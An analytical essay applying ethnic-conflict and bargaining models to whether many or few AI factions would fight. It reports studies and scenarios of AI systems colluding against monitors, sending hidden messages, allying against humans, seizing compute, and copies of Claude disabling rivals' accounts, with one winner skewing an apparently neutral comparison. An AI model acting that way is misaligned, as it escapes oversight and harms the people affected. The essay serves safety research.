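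This suggests that some blocs of the twenty groups would be much easier to maintain than others. If ten groups are Christian and ten are Muslim, the winners can tell who belongs, but a bloc based only on party membership would attract new members as soon as it won. Some of the small groups in a census may therefore already be parts of a larger one, as in Nigeria, which is far more polarized by religion than by ethnicity.

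People do pass as members of other ethnic groups, and markers are often less clear than outsiders assume. Caselli and Coleman describe an experiment in Uganda in which people guessed strangers' ethnic groups from digital images. Members of the largest group, the Baganda, recognized one another about 70 percent of the time, and mistook about 20 percent of outsiders for Baganda. In Sri Lanka, some Tamil families near Colombo gave their children Sinhalese names to protect them during riots.

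Nobody has yet tested the theory directly, because measuring how hard passing is would take experiments like the Ugandan one in many countries. Caselli and Coleman point out that linguistic distance could measure this difficulty. If so, Esteban and colleagues' strong results for P may partly reflect the difficulty of passing rather than differences in what groups want.

A government can create an ethnic marker where appearance and culture don't reliably show which group a person belongs to. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda share a language and a religion, but the state had recorded each person's ethnicity on identity cards since colonial times, and killers used the cards at roadblocks in 1994 to identify Tutsi.

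### Alliances in civil wars

The political scientist Seden Akcinaroglu, cited by Kovacic and Zoli, found that 181 of the 345 rebel groups active between 1946 and 2008 cooperated with another rebel group while fighting the government. So alliances are common, but almost half of the groups never made one.

Fotini Christia's *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) examines how such alliances form and collapse, mainly in Afghanistan and Bosnia. Christia argues that each group wants to be on the winning side, but wants that side to be no larger than necessary so that it shares power with fewer partners. Groups change alliances when the balance of forces changes, and their leaders then justify the new alliance by appealing to a shared religion, language or history.

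In Bosnia, Croats and Bosniaks fought the Serbs together in 1992, fought each other in 1993, and allied again in March 1994. In Afghanistan, the Uzbek commander Abdul Rashid Dostum helped the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud take Kabul in 1992, joined Massoud's enemies in 1994, and returned to Massoud's side after the Taliban captured the city in 1996.

These changes greatly affected the course of both wars but barely alter the indices. Bosnia's population in 1991 was roughly 44 percent Bosniak, 31 percent Serb, 17 percent Croat and 8 percent others, which gives an RQ of 0.82. Counting Bosniaks and Croats as one group raises it only to 0.87.

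The shifting alliances also make it doubtful that blocs should count as groups. The contest model assumes cohesive groups, but a bloc may split next year, so its members have good reason to hold back some of their forces for the next fight. Alliances between states may be more dependable than those between rebel groups, which rarely have anything as formal as a treaty. Bloch reports an early estimate that allied states kept their commitments only 27 percent of the time, and a later estimate of about 75 percent that accounted for what each treaty actually required.

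### Divided rebel movements

A single ethnic group can also be divided, and neither F nor RQ measures this. Kristin Bakke, Kathleen Cunningham and Lee Seymour argued in *A Plague of Initials* (2012) that a movement's fragmentation depends on how many organizations it contains, how strongly shared institutions bind them, and how evenly power is spread among them. Five organizations under a joint command may act as one, while two evenly matched rivals may spend much of their time fighting each other.

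In *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow* (2012), the same three researchers studied movements seeking self-determination, which ranges from more autonomy to full independence. Factions in these movements compete with both the state and one another. More competition between factions was associated with more violence against the state, fighting between factions, and attacks on civilians of the movement's own ethnic group. A faction may attack the government partly to show potential supporters that it is more committed than its rivals.

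Division also makes negotiation harder. Cunningham found in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013) that disputes over self-determination were more likely to become civil wars when the movement was divided. The government can't easily tell what would satisfy all the factions, and no leader can promise that the others will stop fighting. Cunningham (2011) had argued that governments make concessions to divided movements more often, but that those concessions are less likely to settle the dispute.

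Some of this association may run in the other direction, because wars split movements and governments often try to split them. These studies also include only groups that already have a dispute with the state, so they don't show whether a country of many small groups is more likely to have such disputes.

The effect of fragmentation seems to depend on what the small groups want. If twenty groups live in different regions and want different things, each gains little from an alliance, and fragmentation probably makes one large war less likely. If several organizations claim to represent the same people or want to govern the same territory, fragmentation adds possible fights. One organization can fight only the government, but five have five possible fights with the government and ten with one another.

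A government that threatens many groups at once can lead even rivals to cooperate. In Ethiopia, the Eritrean and Tigrayan liberation fronts had different aims, but they cooperated against the military government of Mengistu Haile Mariam and defeated it in 1991. The two fronts went on to govern Eritrea and Ethiopia, which fought a war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of people. Because that war was between states, lists of civil wars exclude it.

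## Would a few large AI factions be more conflict-prone than many small ones?

Some AI safety researchers worry that AI systems with different goals could behave like the Eritrean and Tigrayan fronts, uniting against people or fighting one another and harming people in the process. More varied AI systems could find it harder to unite but have more to fight about.

Here, a faction is a set of AI systems that act together for shared goals against other such sets. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses both conflict and collusion between AI systems. It defines conflict as AI agents with partly opposed goals ending up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. This includes wars, but also lawsuits and overfished lakes. Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The contest model is only about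 fighting, so it covers a small part of conflict in this sense and doesn't cover collusion.

### The case for variety

Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so many AI agents run on the same handful of foundation models. Hammond and colleagues warn that these agents share flaws, and that one fault or security hole could affect all of them at once. They recommend using a wider range of models, watching for agents that behave alike, and introducing updates gradually.

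Sharing a model also weakens AI systems whose job is to watch other AI systems. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that a fleet of AI monitors built on one foundation model has a common blind spot. The standard formula for averages shows how much this can matter. If all the monitors make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then averaging N monitors leaves a fraction

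(1 − r)/N + r

of a single monitor's error variance. With no correlation, ten monitors leave 10 percent of it. With a correlation of 0.3, they leave 37 percent, and even a million monitors leave 30 percent.

Some safety methods set AI systems against each other, for instance by having one model look for faults in another's work. According to Hammond and colleagues, these methods rely on the systems having different objectives and fail if the systems collude. Collusion may be easier for similar systems. An agent facing a near copy of itself can reason that the copy will make the same choice, so both will do better if it cooperates. That reasoning could keep two similar factions from fighting, but it could also lead two systems that should be checking each other to hide each other's faults.

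The number of AI systems may matter as well as their variety. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations that adopted price-setting software. Profit margins rose 28 percent in markets with two competitors and 9 percent across all non-monopoly markets. The software had probably learned not to undercut rivals, which is easier when there is only one rival. But pricing software is far simpler than the AI systems considered here, and a price rise is much easier to coordinate than a seizure of power.

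In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that many powerful AIs would probably be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single AI ends up in control, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many AIs share control, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

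This argument works only if the AIs' chances of being aligned are fairly independent. If ten AIs each have an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent. If all ten come from the same training method, which either works for all of them or fails for all of them, that chance stays at 10 percent. Even if one of the ten is aligned, it may be too weak to protect anyone.

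Another argument for having rival AIs does not require any of them to be aligned. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people but wants what they produce. People are in a weaker position if that AI has no rivals than if it has to compete for their output.

### The case against relying on variety

Models from different developers may be less varied than they look. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that prompts that bypass one model's safety rules can also work on others, and that AI agents seem to be less naturally diverse than people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models were much better than people at settling on the same action, but much worse at choosing different ones when the task required it.

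Even models that differ from one another can fail together. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) mentions that they may rely on the same misleading information or use the same compromised tool, and that a capable AI may learn to manipulate the review process. Variety helps because more things have to go wrong before a harmful action gets through, but it doesn't guarantee that the action will be stopped.

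How the systems interact also matters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a mix of models wherever AI agents decide by consensus. It also advises hiding the agents' first answers from one another and limiting how much of the earlier discussion they see, because false agreement otherwise tends to build up over several rounds.

Different goals also wouldn't necessarily stop AIs from uniting. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* compares them to rival colonial powers, which had long fought each other but still cooperated to exploit the people they colonized. According to the essay, this happens because powerful parties communicate faster and more often with each other than with weaker ones, so they can keep improving their offers to each other while the weaker party rarely gets a chance to make a better one. *What if we made AIs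 debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI models can already send each other secret messages even if their developers trained them separately.

One reader replied to the essay that selfish AIs would conflict with each other as well as with people. AIs that were at least partly aligned with humanity would probably form a coalition around human interests, and the rest might then form a rival one, like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

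These analogies differ mainly in what the strong parties want. The colonial powers in the essay have no stake in the tribe's welfare, while the reply assumes that some powerful AIs care about people. If none do, people might still be able to play one AI off against another, but a rival AI could easily outbid them.

Variety could also lead to more fighting. *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* calls a lack of coordination between AI systems a major source of risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. Hammond and colleagues stress that even AI systems that do exactly what their users want can come into conflict if the users' interests clash. Rivalry between AIs could even cause an attack on people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might confront humans first to gain an advantage over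 the other.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario with commentary, takes no firm position on variety among AIs. If more companies build powerful AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned rises, but so does the chance that at least one is not. Aligned AIs would have human support and could prove their intentions more easily because they would be telling the truth. Misaligned AIs could use harmful methods and act without asking permission, which would help them most where attack is easier than defense.

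### Translating the contest model

Nobody seems to have applied measures of polarization or fractionalization to conflict between AI factions. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) comes closest, using the Esteban-Ray measure to track the opinions of 50 simulated users. But its formula counts every user as a separate group, so group size has no effect and the index amounts to the average difference in opinion. The comparison below is therefore an inference from Esteban and Ray's contest formula, not a finding about AI.

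For AI factions, the equivalent of a group's share of the population is a faction's share of computing power and other resources, such as money, energy and weapons. The number of copies would be a poor measure, because a faction that doubles its copies without adding processors runs each copy at about half the speed. Esteban and Ray allow a group's "size" to stand for its wealth or power. Their assumption that the burden of fighting grows faster than the effort also seems reasonable for AI, since a faction can divert its least useful processors to fighting first.

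The distance between two AI factions is the difference between their goals, which may not match the difference between their designs. Two copies of one model could have opposing goals because they work for rival companies, and two very different models could share goals because they serve the same government. Researchers can use the language tree to approximate distances between ethnic groups, but they have no equivalent for AI factions.

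Copies of one model may be very cohesive, because a copy that cares only about a shared goal has no reason to leave the risks to others, as a selfish rebel would. This is uncertain, though, because copies can have different instructions, users and memories, and an attacker might take control of some of them. Whether a set of copies forms one faction depends on whether they share goals.

Lasting control over how the world is run looks like a public prize, much as control of policy does for ethnic groups. Computing power, energy and land, like oil, look like private prizes.

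### Three ways to divide power

With cohesion set to 1 and all distances set to 1, the formula gives these intensities:

| Division of resources | Wholly public prize | Wholly private prize |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal factions | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One faction with 90%, one with 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Ten equal factions | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Two equal factions have the same scores as two equal ethnic groups, and ten equal factions have the same scores as ten equal ethnic groups. For the 90–10 split, the public score is 0.81 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the private score is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18.

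If the prize is public, two equal factions fight hardest. A 90–10 split and ten equal factions have the same lower score, but for different reasons. In the 90–10 split, the large faction will probably win, and the small one can do little about it. With ten equal factions, each will probably lose, but none has enough resources for extra effort to change its chances much.

When the prize is private, the ranking reverses and ten factions fight harder than two because, as with ethnic groups and oil, each member of a small faction gains more from winning. For a mixed prize, the threshold is the same as before, and two factions fight harder than ten only if more than about 71 percent of the prize is public.

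As in the earlier 80–20 example, the formula's private score for the unequal split, 0.18, is too low. Solving the model exactly gives 0.30, which is still the lowest score in the column.

Realistic differences in goals or cohesion could change the ranking. If two large factions came from similar training and their goals were only a third as far apart as those of ten small factions, their score for a public prize would fall to 0.08, slightly below the 0.09 for the ten. If each of the ten were only half as cohesive as the two large ones, the ten would score 0.45 for a private prize, compared with 0.50 for the two. Large human groups are probably less united than small ones, but a large AI faction need not be, because it may just have more copies of the same model.

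### Is lasting control really a public prize for an AI?

The public column assumes that every member benefits when a group wins control of policy, which suits people better than AI. Under this assumption, an ethnic group with half the population gains five times as much in total as a group with a tenth, so the smaller group has less reason to fight a war over policy.

An AI faction with a fixed goal may not work like this. For example, a faction that wants to cover a desert with solar panels would gain as much from lasting control whether it started with 10 percent or 50 percent of the world's computing power. When victory is worth the same total amount to every faction, the model's equations give the ranking in the private column, even though the winner has nobody to share with. The distance between factions' goals would still matter, because losing to a faction with similar goals would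 be less bad.

So the public column best fits factions that act for people, if those that serve more people also control proportionately more resources. For factions with their own goals, the private column is probably the better guide, whether they are fighting over control or resources. In that case, ten equal factions would fight harder than two over either prize, unless the ten had goals that were much closer together or were much less cohesive.

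### Would the factions fight at all?

The scores apply only once a conflict has begun. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why rational AIs would ever choose a fight that leaves all of them worse off than some agreement would. Others have asked the same question about ethnic groups.

Mayoral and Ray's model of private prizes suggests that peace would be harder to keep among ten equal factions than between two. In that model, a group prefers to fight the rest if it makes up less than a quarter of the total, so each of the ten would be tempted to attack, but neither of the two would. The smaller faction in a 90–10 split would also be tempted. Yet if all ten equal factions fought for themselves, each would expect only 5.5 percent of the prize after subtracting the effort of fighting, compared with 10 percent in peace.

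Peace between two factions could still fail if striking first is a big enough advantage, which the contest formula also ignores. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first AI to become powerful attacks as soon as it can, and a second AI survives only if it has finished preparing its defenses by then. Several AIs therefore survive only if

attack time > lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, defenses take 10, and the second AI is 15 days behind, it is ready on day 25 and survives. If it is 25 days behind, it would not be ready until day 35, and the first AI defeats it.

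That model assumes that the leader always attacks and that the two sides cannot bargain, so it overstates how often an AI would eliminate its rivals. It still helps in thinking about which divisions of power could last. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) considers a world with many AIs more likely than a world with one, partly because the gaps between competitors are narrow and greater intelligence brings less than proportional gains. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, narrow gaps also help several AIs survive, because they mean short lags. But if defenses take longer to prepare than attacks, even a tiny lead is enough for the first AI to win.

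### Alliances between AI factions

If ten factions formed two equal blocs that each acted as a single faction, their polarization and fractionalization scores would match those of two equal factions. Rebel alliances rarely stay this united, because their members expect to fight each other after a victory.

AI factions might be able to solve that problem. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, an American AI called Agent-4 and a Chinese one called Deep-1 have different goals, but neither can defeat the United States alone, so they combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organization. Both AIs are embedded throughout it, so each continues to depend on the other. The essay on alliances against humans suggests that AIs could go further by building a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own and handing it all their resources.

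Both ideas are speculative, and to build a successor, the AIs would have to work out how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend. But if either worked, the number of separate AIs would be an even worse guide to the number of factions than a census of ethnic groups is to the number of sides in a civil war.

### Harm to people outside the fight

The contest model counts only what the participants spend, and people might not be participants. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs, and their preference for many AIs over one depends on such wars being rare. Clifton adds that a conflict that does great harm to people may not do much harm to the AIs, which would then have less reason to avoid it.

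The score also measures effort relative to total resources. If the factions' combined resources grew a hundredfold, a score of 0.09 would mean a hundred times as much fighting, though the number of humans exposed to it might hardly change.

People can also lose from a peace deal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, three AIs avoid a war by dividing space among themselves. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3, an aligned AI that represents the United States and its allies, gets the other 25 percent. Deep-2 and Agent-4 would probably have lost a war, but they get three-quarters of space because Elara-3 is less willing to risk death and destruction.

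Enforcing the deal means shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for several months, which throws the economy into disarray. It also means monitoring people closely for hidden data centers and laboratories. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how likely such a deal is, but it illustrates how an aligned faction's concern for people could weaken its bargaining position. A formula based on shares of resources would not account for this.

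### One dominant faction

The 90–10 split has the lowest score for a private prize and ties for the lowest for a public one. The scores fall to about 0.02 for a private prize and 0.01 for a public one if the large faction's share rises to 99 percent, and both are zero if there is only one faction.

These low scores mean only that nobody is strong enough to fight a dominant faction effectively. That faction could treat people well or badly, and they would have little power to stop or replace it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a single AI in control would have a 90 percent chance of not being aligned, and people would have no rival AI to turn to.

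## Do AI systems behave enough like human groups for the comparison to hold?

The contest model is useful for AI only if AI systems form groups, side with them and sometimes act against outsiders. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done all three in experiments. But their groups are much easier to create and dissolve than ethnic groups, and the models have mostly been openly hostile when researchers gave them a reason to be.

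### Favoring one's own group

Language models learn from human writing, which often contrasts "us" with "them". In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Almost all the base models, which only predict text, favored "us" over "them" about as much as people do. Some of the models trained further to follow instructions did too.

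Sentence completions don't show how agents behave in a group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents would develop shared habits. Copies of one model, usually 24 of them, were paired at random, and each chose a letter from a list. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Although no agent had any information that it belonged to a larger population, every population settled on a single letter.

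Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose a different letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2 percent (one agent in 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 percent. A small AI faction might therefore have far more influence than its size suggests, although agents probably give up a letter more easily than a goal.

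In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) studied rival groups directly, in about 4,400 small societies of LLM agents. In the basic version, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names and spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

When agents could give points without losing any themselves, a group name alone led most models to give their own side about 6 more points out of 10. This gap fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. Ten rounds of shared history then added 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, although in some smaller models the increase disappeared when Chen reworded the prompt.

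Chen also replaced the real history with invented histories. Agents that read about equal treatment showed almost no favoritism, while agents that read that their own group had favored the other group did the same. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it favored its own group by 5.6 points after reading that each group had favored itself. Claude Opus 5.5 favored its own group by only 0.8 points after reading this.

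Chen concludes that the agents were copying what they had seen their group do and had no lasting attachment to the group. People's group loyalty also depends on circumstances, as with the Chewas and Tumbukas, but editing a short log can't reverse it as it can for the agents. Assigning an AI faction a fixed level of cohesion is therefore risky.

### Has anyone varied the number and size of groups?

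Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They mixed agents from three to five openly available model families in two games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75 percent of the votes, and in the other, they had to remove members one at a time by a two-thirds majority. The agents all succeeded or failed together, so none gained from favoring its own family.

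When agents could see family labels, they split into voting blocs along those labels in all 24 experiments. They formed no such blocs in the 12 experiments without labels. The blocs followed the labels even when the labels were false, and arbitrary colors divided the agents as effectively as family names.

The table shows the results for families of equal size, with F and RQ calculated from the group sizes. Alignment is 0 if the blocs are unrelated to the labels and 1 if they match exactly.

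| Agents | Families | F | RQ | Alignment, electing a leader | Alignment, removing members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

As the number of agents rises, alignment and polarization (RQ) fall while fractionalization (F) rises. This pattern is consistent with polarization being the better predictor, but alignment may instead have fallen because larger populations were harder to organize into blocs when each agent could message only two others per round.

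The harm to cooperation also runs in the opposite direction, as it was greater with four families than with three. In the leadership game, labels lowered the success rate by 4 percent with three families and 14 percent with four. In the removal game, they lowered it by 11 percent with three and 39 percent with four.

Del Giudice and colleagues also tried unequal families, such as families of 4, 3 and 2 agents instead of three families of 3. The polarization index RQ is 0.89 in both cases, so comparing them can't show whether polarization matters.

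Chen also varied group sizes. Shared history increased favoritism by 5.8 points in a minority of three agents and by 4.3 points in the majority of nine. This fits the idea that smaller groups are more cohesive, but the evidence is weak because this test used only one model.

Agents were also more willing to leave a persecuted group when they could join a neutral one. With only two groups, almost no victims said they would leave, because they could only join their persecutors. With a neutral third group, many gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave, and at least 82 percent of those who left joined the neutral group. Having more groups could therefore weaken the cohesion of a group under attack.

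Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven small models competing for a shared resource. They usually split into two "tribes" of three and one loner, under a rule Johnson wrote. When the resource was scarce, this split reduced overloads, because a bloc of three can't cause as large a surge in demand as a bloc of seven.

Johnson measures the possible surge by adding up the squared group sizes, which gives 19 for the 3–3–1 split and 49 for a single bloc. That sum equals (1 − F) times the square of the number of agents, where F is fractionalization, so for a given number of agents, greater fractionalization means a smaller possible surge. But the agents were crowding a resource, not attacking one another, and when the resource was plentiful, the tribes made overloads slightly more common.

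Some reports of AI tribes don't involve groups. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses "tribes" for three types of behavior among agents that never communicated.

None of these studies measured hostility while varying the number of groups and keeping the number of agents fixed. The comparison with ethnic groups needs that test.

### From favoritism to hostility

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, measured hostility in a virtual town of 25 AI agents divided into two groups. They repeatedly told the agents that the other group threatened them. Threats to safety and resources produced more hostile acts than threats to values and traditions. In one case, an agent interrupted a discussion to present a plan for dismantling the other group.

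When one group had 80 percent of the town's agents, it committed most of the hostile acts. But the difference in rates per agent was not statistically significant, so the majority may have committed more hostile acts partly because it had more members.

Abdurahman and colleagues chose Mistral models because ChatGPT and Claude tend to suppress hostility. Their results show how agents can behave when someone tells them to feel threatened, but not how often leading AI systems would turn hostile on their own.

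Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a fight that arose without group labels or invented threats. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began disabling one another's accounts and shutting down one another's work.

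Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. So identical systems can fight if their goals clash. Outcomes also varied widely between models, even though every run had three sides.

Conflict between groups is less evident in a larger and freer setting. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Within days, the agents founded 50 forums about religion. Talk of group identity fell from 47–67 percent in the first two days to 14 percent from the fifth day on. The agents may have been imitating human communities from their training data, so this is weak evidence about what they would do with something real at stake.

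### Why fight when fighting is wasteful?

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the damage of war. Suppose factions A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A would win a war with 80 percent probability, and war would do damage worth 0.1 to each side. A expects 0.7 from war and B expects 0.1, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9. The width of this range equals the combined damage to the two sides.

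Private information is one reason they may still fight. Suppose A doesn't know whether B is strong enough to cut A's chance of winning to 40 percent. A weak B would let A have up to 0.9, but a strong B would fight unless A settled for 0.5 or less.

If A demands 0.9 and B turns out to be strong, A gets only 0.3 from the war. Demanding 0.9 still beats a safe demand of 0.5 if A thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B is weak. A strong B would like to reveal its strength, but A can't trust what B says because a weak B would also claim to be strong.

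The other reason is that promises may not be credible. Suppose the factions are equal today, but B will soon open a data center that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent. After that, B won't accept a share below 0.7, so A can get at most 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 it would get by attacking now. B could promise A a larger share, but nothing would force B to keep the promise once the data center opened.

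### Could AI systems solve these problems?

AI systems might be able to make agreements in two ways that people cannot. Clifton suggests that they could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. Clifton also argues that they could make a treaty binding by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

But AI systems might become able to start a war before they can do these things. A faction could also fall behind its rivals while making itself transparent. Learning how hard a very complex system would fight may require simulations that take a lot of computing power. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

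Even perfect inspection wouldn't prevent two factions from making incompatible commitments. If each binds itself to demand 60 percent before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 120 percent. Better ways to commit could make this more likely and also encourage threats.

Clifton's remedy is a backup procedure that both sides follow if their first demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) develops a version for programs that can read each other's code. The programs renegotiate after a clash, and no one ends up worse off than they would have been without renegotiating.

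The problem probably gets harder with more parties. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) shows how promises that depend on other players' choices can produce efficient outcomes in games with two or three players. But if every faction has to inspect every other, two factions need two inspections and ten need 90. If each of the 45 pairs among ten factions has an independent 95 percent chance of making compatible commitments, the chance that all of them do is only about 10 percent.

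That calculation is too pessimistic if the factions have similar training and choose similar terms. A common arbiter would also reduce the 90 inspections to ten, though the factions would first have to agree on one.

In several of Anthropic's tests, three copies of Mythos 5 managed something like this without inspecting each other. They agreed to compare how well their versions of the program performed, and the losers gave way. The winner, however, had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor its own version.

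### How AI factions differ from ethnic groups

Copying AI systems mostly makes conflict more likely. A faction that keeps backups out of its enemy's reach can survive a defeat, so it has less to fear from war. If the damage from war in Fearon's example fell from 0.1 to 0.01 per side, the range of settlements both sides would accept would shrink from 20 percentage points to 2. Copying also lets AI systems inspect each other, which makes conflict less likely, but only once they can understand what they are inspecting.

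Rapid changes in size more clearly raise the risk of conflict. An ethnic group's share of the population usually changes over decades, while an AI faction could double its computing power by seizing a data center. That would give its rivals a reason to attack first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about countries that expect a rival to build superintelligence. Many factions could make this worse, because any of them might be about to pull ahead.

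If AI systems' goals can be edited, conflict between them could become more or less likely. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI might change its own goals to make its promises or threats more believable. Believable promises favor peace, but two factions may have to fight if both have made themselves unable to back down.

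The winner of a conflict between AI systems might also retrain the losers to share its goals. In Caselli and Coleman's model, losers who pass as members of the winning group take a share of the prize, leaving less for the original winners. Retrained AI systems would strengthen the winner without competing for a share, which would make victory more valuable and war more tempting.

The lack of fixed territory probably makes conflict more likely too. A government can offer an ethnic minority control of its own region, but factions that share the same servers are harder to separate. In Abdurahman and colleagues' town, keeping the groups apart substantially reduced the total number of hostile acts. But factions without a homeland have no reason to fight a war of secession.

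Human operators make conflict less likely as long as they stay in control. They can pause agents, change their instructions or, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend, hide the labels that blocs form around. Some agents in Anthropic's test asked for a human to settle the dispute. But operators can also set AI systems against each other, and they can stop a conflict only if they notice it.

Del Giudice and colleagues mention a recent incident in which about 700 of 1,200 separately launched agents organized themselves on a message board, with roles nobody had designed. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the group. Operators could probably shut down a small faction more easily than one with half the world's computing power, but the difference would shrink if the small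 factions organized like this.
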